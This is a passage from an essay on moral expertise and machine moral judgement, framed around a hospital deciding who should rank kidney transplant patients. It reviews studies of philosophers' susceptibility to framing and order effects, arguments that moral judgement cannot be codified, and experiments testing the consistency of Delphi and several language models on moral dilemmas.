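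The samples were small. If about half of the 62 philosophers read each version, the gap between 36% and 9% amounts to roughly eight people. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later looked for the bias in a much larger study and found no significant effect in either group. They think the bias probably does not exist, and they mention another failed attempt to reproduce it. A hospital should therefore give the original result little weight, even though people still cite it against the expertise defence.

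### Extra options and other biases

Adding irrelevant options to a case can also change people's verdicts. In the usual footbridge case, one can only push the man or do nothing. The philosopher Peter Unger predicted that people would find pushing more acceptable if the case also offered several intermediate options, even though the original two stayed the same. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested this with lay people and moral philosophers, using a version with four extra options. Pushing the man was rated more acceptable in that version.

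Horvath reports that the philosophers were no less susceptible than the lay people. The philosophers' answers showed a highly statistically significant difference depending on whether they saw the two-option or the six-option version first, while the difference among lay people was not significant. This does not prove that philosophers are more susceptible, since one group's result can be significant and another's not when the true effects are similar. But it suggests that if the transplant unit's screen lists four other patients who cannot receive this kidney, their presence could alter how a reviewer ranks Mr Hale and Mrs Osei.

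Horvath and Wiegmann's larger study covered five biases, each in a different moral case. In one, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but this will draw the shark towards a fisherman, who will die. Half of the participants rated the claim that he should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For the other half, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. The other four cases used the wording of the disease problem, mental accounting (treating the same cost differently depending on how one categorises it), the actor-observer difference, and a decoy option.

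Over the five cases combined, the changes significantly influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. By the usual two-sided standard, the effect was significant for both groups in the version of the disease problem, and for lay people alone in the shark case. By a more lenient standard, the changes influenced philosophers in three of the five cases and lay people in four.

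Horvath and Wiegmann think the philosophers had a real advantage in the shark case. But in the discussion below their article, Wiegmann acknowledged that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of biases they had tested, though he would bet on its holding up. They also say that nobody could have predicted without experiments where the philosophers would do better. A hospital that relied on an ethicist's training would therefore not know which influences she could resist.

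The results count even more strongly against mastery. Philosophers' average ratings in these five cases were close to lay people's, and the difference was far smaller than the gap between a chess master and a club player. Horvath adds that philosophers rarely find out whether an irrelevant factor has swayed them, and that people are slow to accept evidence of their own biases. He also cites research in which chess masters showed order effects but grandmasters did not. If only very high mastery brings immunity to these effects, moral philosophers are unlikely to acquire it from seminars, because nobody can correct their verdicts the way a computer corrects a chess move.

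### What defenders can still say

The experiments don't settle whether trolley and shark cases are too artificial to show how well an ethicist would judge a real patient. Ethicists may well be more consistent about informed consent than about runaway boxcars. But trolley cases are a large part of what moral philosophers study, and expertise in other fields tends to be narrow. If years of studying these cases do not make philosophers' verdicts on them more consistent, the hospital needs some reason to expect more consistent verdicts on cases they have studied less.

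Rini's main objection is that a quick answer to a questionnaire is not what moral philosophers mean by a considered judgement. She takes the idea from John Rawls, who in 1951 reserved the term for judgements that people make confidently, with attention to the facts, about cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to arise in ordinary life. The judgements must also be stable over time and between judges. A philosopher whose answers change with the order of the cases has not reached a considered judgement, but Rini thinks this may do no harm as long as the philosopher recognises it and doesn't build on those answers.

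The 2015 study addresses part of this objection. A minute or more of guided reflection did not help, and people who said their opinions were stable were no steadier than the rest. They may have said so too readily, since few professionals like to call their own views unstable. A minute is also much less than the months a philosopher might spend on an article. The data therefore suggest that an ethicist does not make her judgments steadier by pausing over a file. Weeks of work and criticism from colleagues might still help, but most transplant decisions have to be made sooner than that.

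The most promising reply is that ethicists' expertise lies in argument. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen examined well-known thought experiments and argue that philosophers usually support their verdicts with reasons instead of appealing to intuition. Horvath agrees that this is often true, but names Frances Kamm as a moral philosopher who openly relies on intuitions about cases. Critics reply that every argument starts from premises, some of which may also rest on intuition. Horvath answers that this would have to be shown case by case, and that the premises are often general principles, which experimenters have hardly tested.

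Some evidence suggests that philosophers do reason better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite two studies. In one, Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. In the other, philosophers did better on short mathematical problems designed to tempt people into a wrong intuitive answer. Both studies tested skills a hospital could use, but neither shows that philosophers reach better moral conclusions.

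Reading a case accurately may be another such skill. Schindler and Saint-Germier gave philosophers and lay people six thought experiments from outside ethics and asked them, among other things, whether each case was possible and which of its features were relevant. Horvath reports that the two groups' interpretations differed significantly, although the overall pattern of answers was similar. Their verdicts differed significantly in three of the six cases. Better reading might also explain the result in the shark case. One commenter suggested that the words "being killed" made lay people imagine that the man on the pier wanted the fisherman dead. Horvath replied that the story gives no reason to think so, and that philosophers would therefore still have an advantage if they understood the case better.

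### Who else might be a moral expert

In 1972, Peter Singer described a moral expert as someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well and has plenty of time to gather information and think. Such a person could argue very well and still judge cases inconsistently. She might also behave no better than anyone else, and Tobia and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is true of ethicists. A hospital would learn little from her doctorate about whether she was brave enough to contradict a senior surgeon.

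Hospitals and governments appoint ethicists. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) note in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* that people still ask moral experts for help and put them in charge of ethics boards, even though academics dispute whether moral expertise exists.

Clinical ethicists, judges and experienced carers might also judge moral cases better than other people, as academic philosophers might. A clinical ethicist advises staff and families about particular patients and may hear what happened afterwards. She could therefore learn to recognise when a family is pressing a patient to agree, a skill that the trolley experiments do not measure. A judge decides many disputes and finds out when a higher court overturns her ruling, but this feedback teaches her what the higher court thinks, just as a panel's feedback would teach the nurse to predict the panel. An experienced carer knows what illness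 does to a patient's daily life. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill could hold for much of what she notices, though not for her view of who deserves an organ.

Experience with serious decisions does not by itself protect people from framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more likely than college students or other adults to show a framing effect on the disease problem. Analysts' work differs in many ways from that of clinical ethicists or carers, so the hospital would have to test ethicists and carers directly.

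### Choosing a reviewer

A degree in ethics is weak evidence that someone will judge cases more consistently than the nurse. The hospital can get better evidence by giving every candidate the same consistency test as the nurse, using pairs of patients who are hard to choose between.

Even this test would detect only large differences. Suppose the nurse tends to reverse 20% of her verdicts and the ethicist 10%. With 100 pairs each, the difference would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. The hospital would need several hundred pairs to rank two fairly similar candidates with any confidence. It might do better to reduce the influence of order and wording on everyone by changing how choices are presented, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman recommend.

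The hospital could still hire the ethicist to examine reasons. If the nurse says that Mrs Osei should come first because she looks after her grandchildren, the ethicist can ask whether the hospital moved other carers up the list last month, and whether it would be willing to tell childless patients about such a rule. The ethicist should write down which considerations should count before she opens the files. Otherwise she may react to the patients first and then find a principle to justify her reaction, more skilfully than most people would.

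## Testing the argument that machines cannot learn what intuition tracks

If the hospital could train a machine to judge as well as the nurse or an ethicist, it could do without both of them. The argument for human review rules this out with its second premise, that machines cannot learn to respond to the moral features that people pick up by intuition.

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defended a claim of this kind in their 2015 work on autonomous weapons. Their argument relies on the idea of codifiability. Moral judgement is codifiable if a finite set of rules captures what a person of good judgement would decide in every case.

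1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, because machines follow step-by-step instructions.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues admit they may be wrong, but they think if they are right, no future advance in AI will make a difference. They also object that a machine could not act for the right reasons, which would be a fault even if its verdicts were all correct.

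People who say that machines lack moral judgement may mean that machines will give more wrong verdicts than a good human judge. Others may mean that a machine could give the right verdicts without understanding the reasons for them, or that it would do well on cases like those it learned from but badly on new kinds of case. A hospital that wants kidneys to go to the right patients should worry about wrong verdicts, on familiar cases or new ones. It should worry about a machine's lack of understanding only if that leads to wrong verdicts, or if patients are owed a decision by someone who understands the reasons for it.

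### Why moral judgement might have no rulebook

Purves and colleagues cite John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, among others, for their second premise. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Suppose the hospital gives each kidney to whoever has waited longest. It soon adds an exception for a patient who will die within the week without one. Then a dying patient refuses a transplant, so the exception needs its own exception. McDowell thinks nobody could complete the list of exceptions.

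Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, goes further and argues that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all, partly because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. If Mr Hale wants a transplant, his family's eagerness counts in favour of going ahead, because he will have help at home. If he is privately reluctant, the same eagerness counts against it, because his family may be pressing him to agree.

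The link to machines comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research for decades. He argued that a computer has to work from a discrete list of instructions, and that no such list could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions, which people have but cannot fully state.

Purves and colleagues also point out that even philosophers who believe in principles, such as Mill and Ross, think people need judgement to apply them. This is true but weaker than the second premise. A utilitarian can hold that one short principle settles every case and still need good judgement to foresee each act's consequences.

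McDowell's test uses intuition to decide when a rule has gone wrong, but when the two conflict, the intuition may be wrong instead. People reverse themselves on about one in five hard kidney pairs, and no consistent set of rules could match verdicts that change from one day to the next. So a rulebook could give the right answer for every such pair and still fail to reproduce what people say.

Some apparent reversals may also be cases in which one reason outweighs another. The philosopher Marcello Guarini discusses a large man stuck in the only way out of a cave, where everyone inside will die unless they kill him. Someone who thinks the killing permissible might conclude that killing no longer counts against the act. Guarini compares two variants, one in which the others can clear the exit by gravely wounding the man and one in which they need only ask him to make an effort. The killing seems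 much more like the wounding than like the request, which would be hard to explain if killing no longer counted against the act. The eager family is a better example for Dancy, since its eagerness does seem to count in favour in some cases and against in others. A defender of principles could say that support for what the patient himself wants always counts in favour, but Dancy would expect to find an exception to that as well.

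### How a network learns a reason that reverses

Even if Dancy is right about reasons, a machine can learn, without being told the rule, that a reason counts for an action in some cases and against it in others. Suppose a panel has scored how strong the case was for going ahead with some past transplants.

| Patient | Family | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | Not eager | 1 |
| Willing | Eager | 2 |
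| Reluctant | Not eager | −1 |
| Reluctant | Eager | −2 |

An eager family raises the score by 1 if the patient is willing and lowers it by 1 if he is reluctant. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each factor cannot fit these scores, because it would add the same amount for an eager family in both cases.

A neural network can fit them because it has hidden units, which combine the inputs before they reach the output. Let *E* be 1 if the family is eager and 0 if not, and let *R* be 1 if the patient is reluctant and 0 if not. Give the network one hidden unit, *H*, which is 1 only when *E* and *R* are both 1. The network's output is then

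score = *a* + *b* × *E* + *c* × *R* + *d* × *H*

Training starts with arbitrary values for the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The computer calculates a score for one of the past cases, compares it with the panel's score, and slightly adjusts each weight that affected the score to reduce the error. After many passes through the four cases, the weights settle at *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = −2 and *d* = −2. For a reluctant patient with an eager family, the output is 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −2, the same as the panel's score. In a real network, the computer also adjusts how the hidden units combine the inputs, so nobody has to know beforehand that eagerness and reluctance matter together.

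A person could turn this small network back into a written rule by hand, but not a network with millions of weights, which may contain a vast number of such interactions.

Whether the first premise is true therefore depends on what "codifiable" means. If it means that people could write the rules down and follow them, McDowell may well be right that moral judgement is not codifiable, but the first premise is false, because a network can learn without such rules. If it means that some finite program would give the right verdicts, the first premise is true, because a trained network is a finite program. But the second premise then needs much more support than McDowell or Dancy provides, since people's failure to finish a rulebook is weak evidence about programs too long for anyone to read.

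A computer might be able to use a moral principle too long for any person to consciously reason with. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, illustrates the difference in length with the operating system Debian 4.0, which has over 200 million lines of code. He estimates that these would fill about 1,000 printed volumes.

If the hospital describes every patient on a fixed form, and each description has one right verdict, then some finite program can give the right verdict for every description. Thirty yes-or-no questions allow 2³⁰ descriptions, or just over a billion, and a table with one row for each could list all the verdicts. A particularist would reply that two patients with identical answers can differ in a way that matters morally. That is a good objection to the form, but it applies equally to a nurse who sees only the form.

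### A network trained on moral cases

Dancy himself would reject the first premise. When critics asked how anybody could learn right from wrong without principles, he suggested that neural networks might show how.

Guarini took up the suggestion and built a network that classifies short stories about two people, Jack and Jill. It takes in each story one phrase at a time, including who acts, whether they kill the other person or allow them to die, and the motive or the consequence. After each phrase, the network copies the values of its 24 hidden units into a kind of working memory, so earlier phrases can affect how it processes later ones. Guarini gave the network no moral rules. He trained it on 59 cases labelled permissible or impermissible and tested it on 267 others.

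Some of Guarini's cases resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. In four of the training cases, labelled "impermissible", someone kills to escape a burden that was forced on them. In four others, labelled "permissible", someone escapes such a burden by allowing a death. The test set contained 33 new cases of each kind. The network classified all the killings as impermissible and all the cases of allowing a death as permissible.

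Guarini then tried to find out how the network did this. He gave it the bare statement that Jill kills Jack, which was not in its training data, and it classified the case as impermissible. When he replaced the act with a meaningless input and kept the freedom from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. So the killing seemed to count towards "impermissible" and the freedom towards "permissible", with the killing counting more. He concludes that the network's behaviour is best described by modest standards, which fix whether a feature counts for or against an act but leave open how much. This is evidence against Dancy's hope that networks would do without anything like a principle. It also shows that a network can learn to weigh competing considerations that nobody has ranked for it.

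Guarini's descriptions already state that an act was a killing and that the motive was revenge or self-defence, so a person had picked out much of what mattered morally before the network started. A nurse on a hospital ward, by contrast, has to recognise that a daughter's daily visits have turned into pressure. The network also learned from labels that Guarini chose, so the experiment shows that it could match his verdicts but not that they were right.

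His reply to more extreme versions of Dancy's view applies to people and machines alike. If no feature even usually counted for or against an act, a person would have to remember the verdict on each case separately and would have nothing to go on in a new case. Dancy avoids this problem by allowing that features have default tendencies. But if some regularity lets the nurse apply what she learned from one patient to the next, a machine with the same information might find it too.

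### Whether a program can have tacit knowledge

Dreyfus could object that a program that fits people's verdicts still knows nothing. But Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that tacit knowledge is possible in language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, usually by predicting the next word.

Budding takes her definition of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. Two programs might both correctly complete sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised each sentence separately, while the other uses the same internal component for all of them, although no line of its code states that the tower is in Paris. By Davies's definition, only the second has tacit knowledge. An experimenter can tell the programs apart because changing one memorised sentence in the first affects only that sentence, while changing the shared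 component in the second changes all its answers about the tower's location.

Meng and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They edited it to place the Eiffel Tower in a different city, and found that its answers to reworded prompts usually changed too, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have found where the model stores the fact.

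These experiments concern landmarks and capitals. A comparable moral experiment would alter whatever a model uses to represent coercion and check whether its verdicts changed across cases of blackmail, threats and overbearing families. Davies's definition is narrower than what Dreyfus had in mind, because it leaves out bodily skill. Budding's argument is a good answer to the claim that a computer can know only what somebody has written into it, but it leaves open whether a model has the knowledge that a nurse gains from years of handling patients.

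### The argument from the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, tries to use mathematics to establish a limit on machines. He starts from a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936, which implies that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, *D*, which reads the text of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the checker's output is yes, *D* runs forever, and if it is no, *D* stops. So when *D* is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker's output is that it will stop, and stops if the output is that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

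Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned from examples to destroy military targets, limit harm to civilians and respect international law. After it decides to strike an airbase, a group of civilians gathers beside the target, and the drone has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike without having reached a new decision. Passamonti argues from Turing's theorem that nobody can build a checker that guarantees in advance that the drone will reach a decision. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, so he concludes that the drone is not one.

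The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program always finishes, and for many trained networks this is easy. If all the units in neighbouring layers of Guarini's network are connected, it needs 792 multiplications for each phrase. A case with five phrases therefore takes 3,960, and then the network stops. Passamonti stresses that nobody can read the moral knowledge in a trained network, but people can count the network's steps without reading that knowledge.

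Other programs could run forever, but their designers can set a time limit. The drone could turn back if it failed to decide within half a second. In Passamonti's story, it strikes by default because somebody designed it that way. He also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, though people freeze too. He concedes that the drone may be able to compute some of its decisions, so the theorem is no reason for a hospital to expect wrong rankings.

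### Verdicts without feeling

Other philosophers argue that moral judgement requires consciousness. Kenneth Himma thinks an agent needs it to deliberate and understand. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that they cannot respond to reasons because they feel nothing.

The argument may be right about understanding, since a machine that had never suffered might class torture as wrong without grasping what is so bad about it. But that verdict would still be right, and nothing in the argument so far explains why the machine's other verdicts should be worse than a person's.

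One possible explanation is that people seem to need feelings to judge well. The brain-damaged patients in the gambling experiment, for instance, felt no unease about the losing decks and kept drawing from them. But a simple program would learn to avoid those decks by keeping a running average of each deck's results. The other players' brains used what they had learned about the decks by producing unease, and a program can use the same information in another way.

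Railton (2020) takes a similar view of moral learning in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. He thinks a machine could have this capacity without emotions, as long as it could work out people's states from their behaviour and give weight to their goals. He compares such a machine to a translation program. Most readers feel a pang of nostalgia at the line "Where are the snows of yesteryear?", but a program could choose "yesteryear" over the flat "previous years" without feeling one. He also points out that governments and companies make commitments and keep to norms without having a unified consciousness.

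Companies are a weaker example than he suggests, because people with feelings make their decisions. Psychopaths are also an imperfect test of what happens when feeling is missing. According to Railton, they have problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes too, any of which could explain their behaviour. Purves and colleagues acknowledge evidence that psychopaths can recognise moral facts but are not moved by them. If so, their trouble is more with motivation than with moral judgement.

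Feelings may still give people information that a machine lacks. Someone who has been badly sick has some idea what a patient means by saying that dialysis exhausts and nauseates him. A machine has to rely on what patients report, and may give their symptoms too little weight if they play them down.

### Learning from examples without a human life

Graff's objection, that machines lack the shared human background people rely on to understand moral examples, applies even to machines that learn without rules.

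Any set of examples fits more than one pattern. Suppose the hospital trains a model on cases in which a nurse stopped a transplant because the family was pressing the patient. The model might learn to detect the pressure, or only that relatives visited every day. A new nurse would see at once that the pressure was the reason, because she has relatives herself. Budding describes a real case in which a program for recognising pictures of horses had learned to look for a watermark, because all the horse pictures in its data carried one.

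More examples help if they are varied. Suppose a wrong pattern agrees with the right one in 90% of cases. The chance that it fits all 50 randomly chosen examples is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if every family that visited daily in this hospital was also overbearing, the wrong pattern would fit every example, however many the hospital collected. To rule that pattern out, the hospital would need cases from another hospital where some families who visit daily are devoted but not overbearing.

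Railton thinks that people learn much of their shared background, and that machines could learn in a similar way. He describes how adults learn from mistaken expectations. This kind of learning starts in infancy, and by nine months babies can work out what someone is trying to do. By three or four, children in a range of cultures will question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, though nobody has taught them to. Railton suggests that a machine could start with curiosity and a provisional trust in others, watch people for countless hours, and learn through shared tasks. He says he has no expertise in building one. Language models already have access to part of the human background, because people have written a great deal about subjects such as overbearing relatives.

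His classroom polls suggest that much of this background may go into a quick moral verdict. About 75% of his students say that one should not push the man off the footbridge to stop the runaway trolley. Physical violence doesn't seem to be the only reason, because 60% to 70% also object to beckoning a man on to the track so that his body stops the trolley, which involves no contact. Yet 70% to 90% approve of waving five workers off the track when another man will see the signal, step on to the track and die.

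Railton then asked how the students' trust in a roommate would change if the roommate had done each of these things. Pushing and beckoning mostly lowered their trust, while waving mostly left it unchanged. He thinks his students judge an act partly by asking what sort of person would do it. He stresses that the polls were informal, but they fit his view that intuition depends on a rich model of other people.

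If he is right, a machine would need such a model to match people's verdicts. It could build one by predicting how people behave, though this would teach it what people do and approve of, including their prejudices. The hospital might also not want the machine to copy everything that intuition tracks. Whether the decision-maker would be a trustworthy roommate matters less when a formula makes the decision. Railton saw his students' views on self-driving cars change in this way. Over several years, support for programming a car to sacrifice its one passenger to save five pedestrians rose from 35% to 65%. He suspects that the students had stopped thinking of the car as a person and begun to think about general rules.

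### Practical wisdom and new kinds of case

Aristotle set a more demanding standard. He thought that good conduct requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons allow for the sake of argument that a machine could reach the moral level of a nice teenager, who means well and acts well in ordinary situations, but they deny that it could become a wise adult. A trained system can only extend the patterns in its examples or the rules used in its training, and they think neither is a reliable guide to when to break a rule or which of two values matters more.

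In one example from Groff and Symons, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day but has a chance to fulfil a lifelong wish to hear the band Primus. A wise adult might forgive him for going, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. Groff and Symons doubt that a machine could rank the promise against the wish. They ask whether, if it learned the ranking from further training examples, something else might then have to rank that training against other considerations.

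A network that learns from overall verdicts does not face this regress. Guarini's network learned how much weight to give killing relative to freedom from a burden while learning to classify whole cases. Its ranking came from whoever labelled the cases, so it could be foolish, but people also get their rankings from somewhere. Groff and Symons illustrate their claims about machines with chatbots from 2022, which are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

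People who argue that machines cannot learn what intuition tracks also compare the machine with a person who judges wisely by definition. Like most patients, they would hesitate to let anybody with a teenager's judgement make difficult medical decisions. But a hospital has to choose between a machine and the people it employs, and it cannot assume that its staff are wise in Aristotle's sense.

None of these arguments shows that machines cannot match people's verdicts. The argument from feeling gives some support to the view that machines do not understand moral reasons. The argument from practical wisdom does too, if understanding requires such wisdom. Graff's objection and Groff and Symons's doubts better support a warning that a machine with a good record may fail on new kinds of cases.

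The small network shows how this can happen. Suppose its training data had included no reluctant patients with eager families. The hidden unit *H* would have been 0 in every example, so training would never have changed its weight, *d*. If *d* had started at 0, the network would have learned to reproduce the other three scores exactly, and the hospital would have seen no errors before the first reluctant patient with an eager family. The network would have given that patient a score of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, where the panel would have given −2.

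A nurse who had never met such a patient might do better, because she knows from life outside the ward what family pressure is like. But unfamiliar problems mislead people too, as Greene argues, so the hospital cannot assume she will do better on every new kind of case.

Software can detect some new kinds of case. Guarini compares cases using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average of a group, allowing for how much each feature varies and which features tend to go together. The hospital could use the same measure to flag patients who are unlike those in the training data, such as a patient with an unusual combination of age, illness and waiting time. But it would miss a patient whose reluctance nobody had recorded.

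## Testing what a machine has learned about moral judgement

No argument so far rules out a machine that judges cases as well as the nurse, so the hospital would have to test the machine it has. Researchers compare a model's verdicts with people's, check whether the verdicts change when they shouldn't, look at the motives and reasons that go with them, or ask people to rate the model's answers. The results go out of date quickly, so experiments on models from before 2025 are now more useful for showing what can go wrong than for measuring what current models do.

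### Agreement with people's verdicts

Delphi is a program that takes a short description of an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and returns a judgement, in this case "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues put a first version online in 2021 and described how they built it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in 2025. They started with a language model that already had some training in common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, had supplied the judgements for four earlier collections. Most of these workers were educated, white and American. The training resembled that of the small network for reluctant patients and eager families, but adjusted 11 billion weights instead of four.

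Delphi's answers agreed with people's 92.8% of the time on examples that Jiang and colleagues had kept out of its training. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2023, reached 79.5%. The comparison favours Delphi, which had been trained on over a million judgements from the same collections, while GPT-4's instructions included none. When Jiang and colleagues put a few sample judgements before each question, the score of an older model, GPT-3, rose from 60.2% to 82.8%. Much of GPT-4's shortfall may therefore be due to unfamiliarity with how the crowdworkers answered.

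Delphi did fairly well with few examples. Trained on 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 judgements, it reached 86.9% accuracy. With all of the data it reached 93.2% on a similar measure, so a thousand times as many examples only cut the error rate by about half. A hospital with a couple of thousand past decisions might do fairly well on ordinary cases, but the remaining errors would be much harder to remove.

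Delphi also responds to context. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. A filter that looked only for the word "killing" would treat all three the same. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 such situations by adding details to simple acts. Whenever a detail changed people's judgements, it changed Delphi's in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount.

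Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. It also made mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues say that unusual queries can cause these, and give the example "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which few crowdworkers would have thought to write a judgement about.

To look for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which produced 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of cases. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or social class, and poor and homeless people fared worst. When the wording changed to say that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the original answers may have described how people are treated rather than judged how they should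 be. A transplant unit with poor patients on its waiting list would still want to know the rate for groups defined by wealth or class before relying on the overall rate.

### Whether predicting verdicts is judging

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) examines the 2021 version of Delphi and concludes that programs of this kind are "unsafe at any accuracy". It compares the method to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight because the high guesses balanced the low ones. There is no such measurement to check a moral judgement against, and people's errors do not balance out if most of them share a prejudice. The paper gives the example of discrimination against Roma, which most people support in some parts of Europe. A program trained on verdicts from such a place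 could be wrong about the Roma every time and still agree almost perfectly with the people there.

Agreement does not establish that moral judgements are correct, whether they come from machines or a panel of nurses. But if a program disagrees with nearly everyone about a clear case, such as whether to give someone an organ he has refused, the program is almost certainly wrong.

Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think. A program that outputs "you shouldn't" is prescribing something, whatever its builders intended. Whether the output is a prescription seems to depend on how people use it. A sociologist could treat it as a forecast of a survey, but a hospital that follows it is using it to make a decision and has to answer for the result.

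Their deepest worry is that nobody can argue with a score, when moral views have improved because people argued with the majority, as opponents of slavery did. Yet the nurse who cannot say what troubles her gives her colleagues nothing to argue with either. A hospital could preserve debate by publishing the verdicts it used for training, hearing appeals and retraining the model when its committee changes its mind. The objection is stronger against Delphi than it would be against a model trained on a committee's recorded decisions, because Delphi learned from crowdworkers' verdicts on short phrases, which involved no debate.

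Some of the training examples have little to do with morality. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is sensible health advice. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included social conventions as well as moral rules, because some psychologists see no clear line between them, but advice about an allergy is neither. Correct answers to such examples raise Delphi's accuracy without showing anything about its moral judgement.

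Jiang and colleagues concede in their 2025 account that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions, and that a model of this type needs principles to correct the prejudices it learns. They present their method as a large-scale version of one that John Rawls proposed in 1951. But Rawls wanted considered judgements, and a quick label on a phrase with almost no context hardly counts as one.

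### The same dilemma in another format

Consistency tests don't require deciding who is right. In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues asked the public whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024) put similar dilemmas to several language models and concluded that most models' answers matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

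Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a flaw in how Takemoto's program generated the dilemmas. In about three-quarters of the dilemmas about numbers, "Case 1" favoured the larger group. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer saving more people. For the same reason, it would have seemed to prefer pets to humans and men to women. One of the models, Llama-2-7B, heavily favoured one label, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

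They then balanced the dilemmas and presented each one in 16 formats. They swapped the labels, changed the order of the options, altered the punctuation or asked which case was better "for you". For comparison, they wrote easy cases in which the car could either kill some people or spare them. The table shows how often four models from 2023 and 2024 gave the same answer to a dilemma in all 16 formats, and how often they answered an easy case correctly in all 16.

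| Model | Same answer to a dilemma in all 16 formats | Right answer to an easy case in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.6% | 64.5% |

The smaller models plainly were not judging the dilemmas. The largest, Llama-3.1-70B, is harder to assess. Someone with an independent 20% chance of departing from her original answer in each of the 15 other formats would give the same answer in all 16 only 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵). Llama-3.1-70B did so more often. On average, its answers differed from those it gave in the original format in about 16% of cases when the options were "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% when they were "(A)" and "(B)". People also reverse their verdicts on hard kidney pairs about one time in five, but the people in that study saw the pairs again on other days, and nobody has shown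 that swapping "Case 1" for "(A)" would affect their verdicts.

On the easy cases, Llama-3.1-70B was right 99% of the time with one set of labels and 94% with the other. The 64.5% figure is much lower mainly because a few formats disrupted its answers, such as one that listed option B before option A. The model was far more consistent on easy cases than on hard ones, as were the people who chose between kidney patients.

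A hospital can use these results as a checklist by giving its model every pair of patients in both orders and with several sets of labels. It can treat any change in the verdict as a sign that the model has no stable answer for that pair. The test is more practical with a model than with the nurse because a computer can run it in seconds and does not remember its earlier answers.

### Context and emotion

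Some changes to a case should not affect how it is judged, but others may matter morally. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied changes known to affect people's judgements. They used dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, such as killing the leader of a gang to save hostages. One variation spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family.

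Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, asking about each case 60 times in different formats so that the effects of labels and order would average out. In the original dilemmas, most models usually kept to the rule. The variations made nearly all of them more likely to break it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that firmly kept to the rule at first shifted about as much as the others. They also cite evidence from Cheung and colleagues (2025) that language models amplify people's cognitive biases.

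Not every shift is an error. Many people think that a parent may do for her child what she may not do for a stranger, and a model that ignored the difference would seem obtuse to them. In a survey of 132 people, Sauter and Schirmer found shifts of 12 points when the victims were family, 10 or 11 when the suffering was vivid, and 8 when the benefit was explicit. Most of the models, by contrast, shifted most when the benefit was explicit. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether it shifted on the same cases as they did. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the comparison with any single model is rough.

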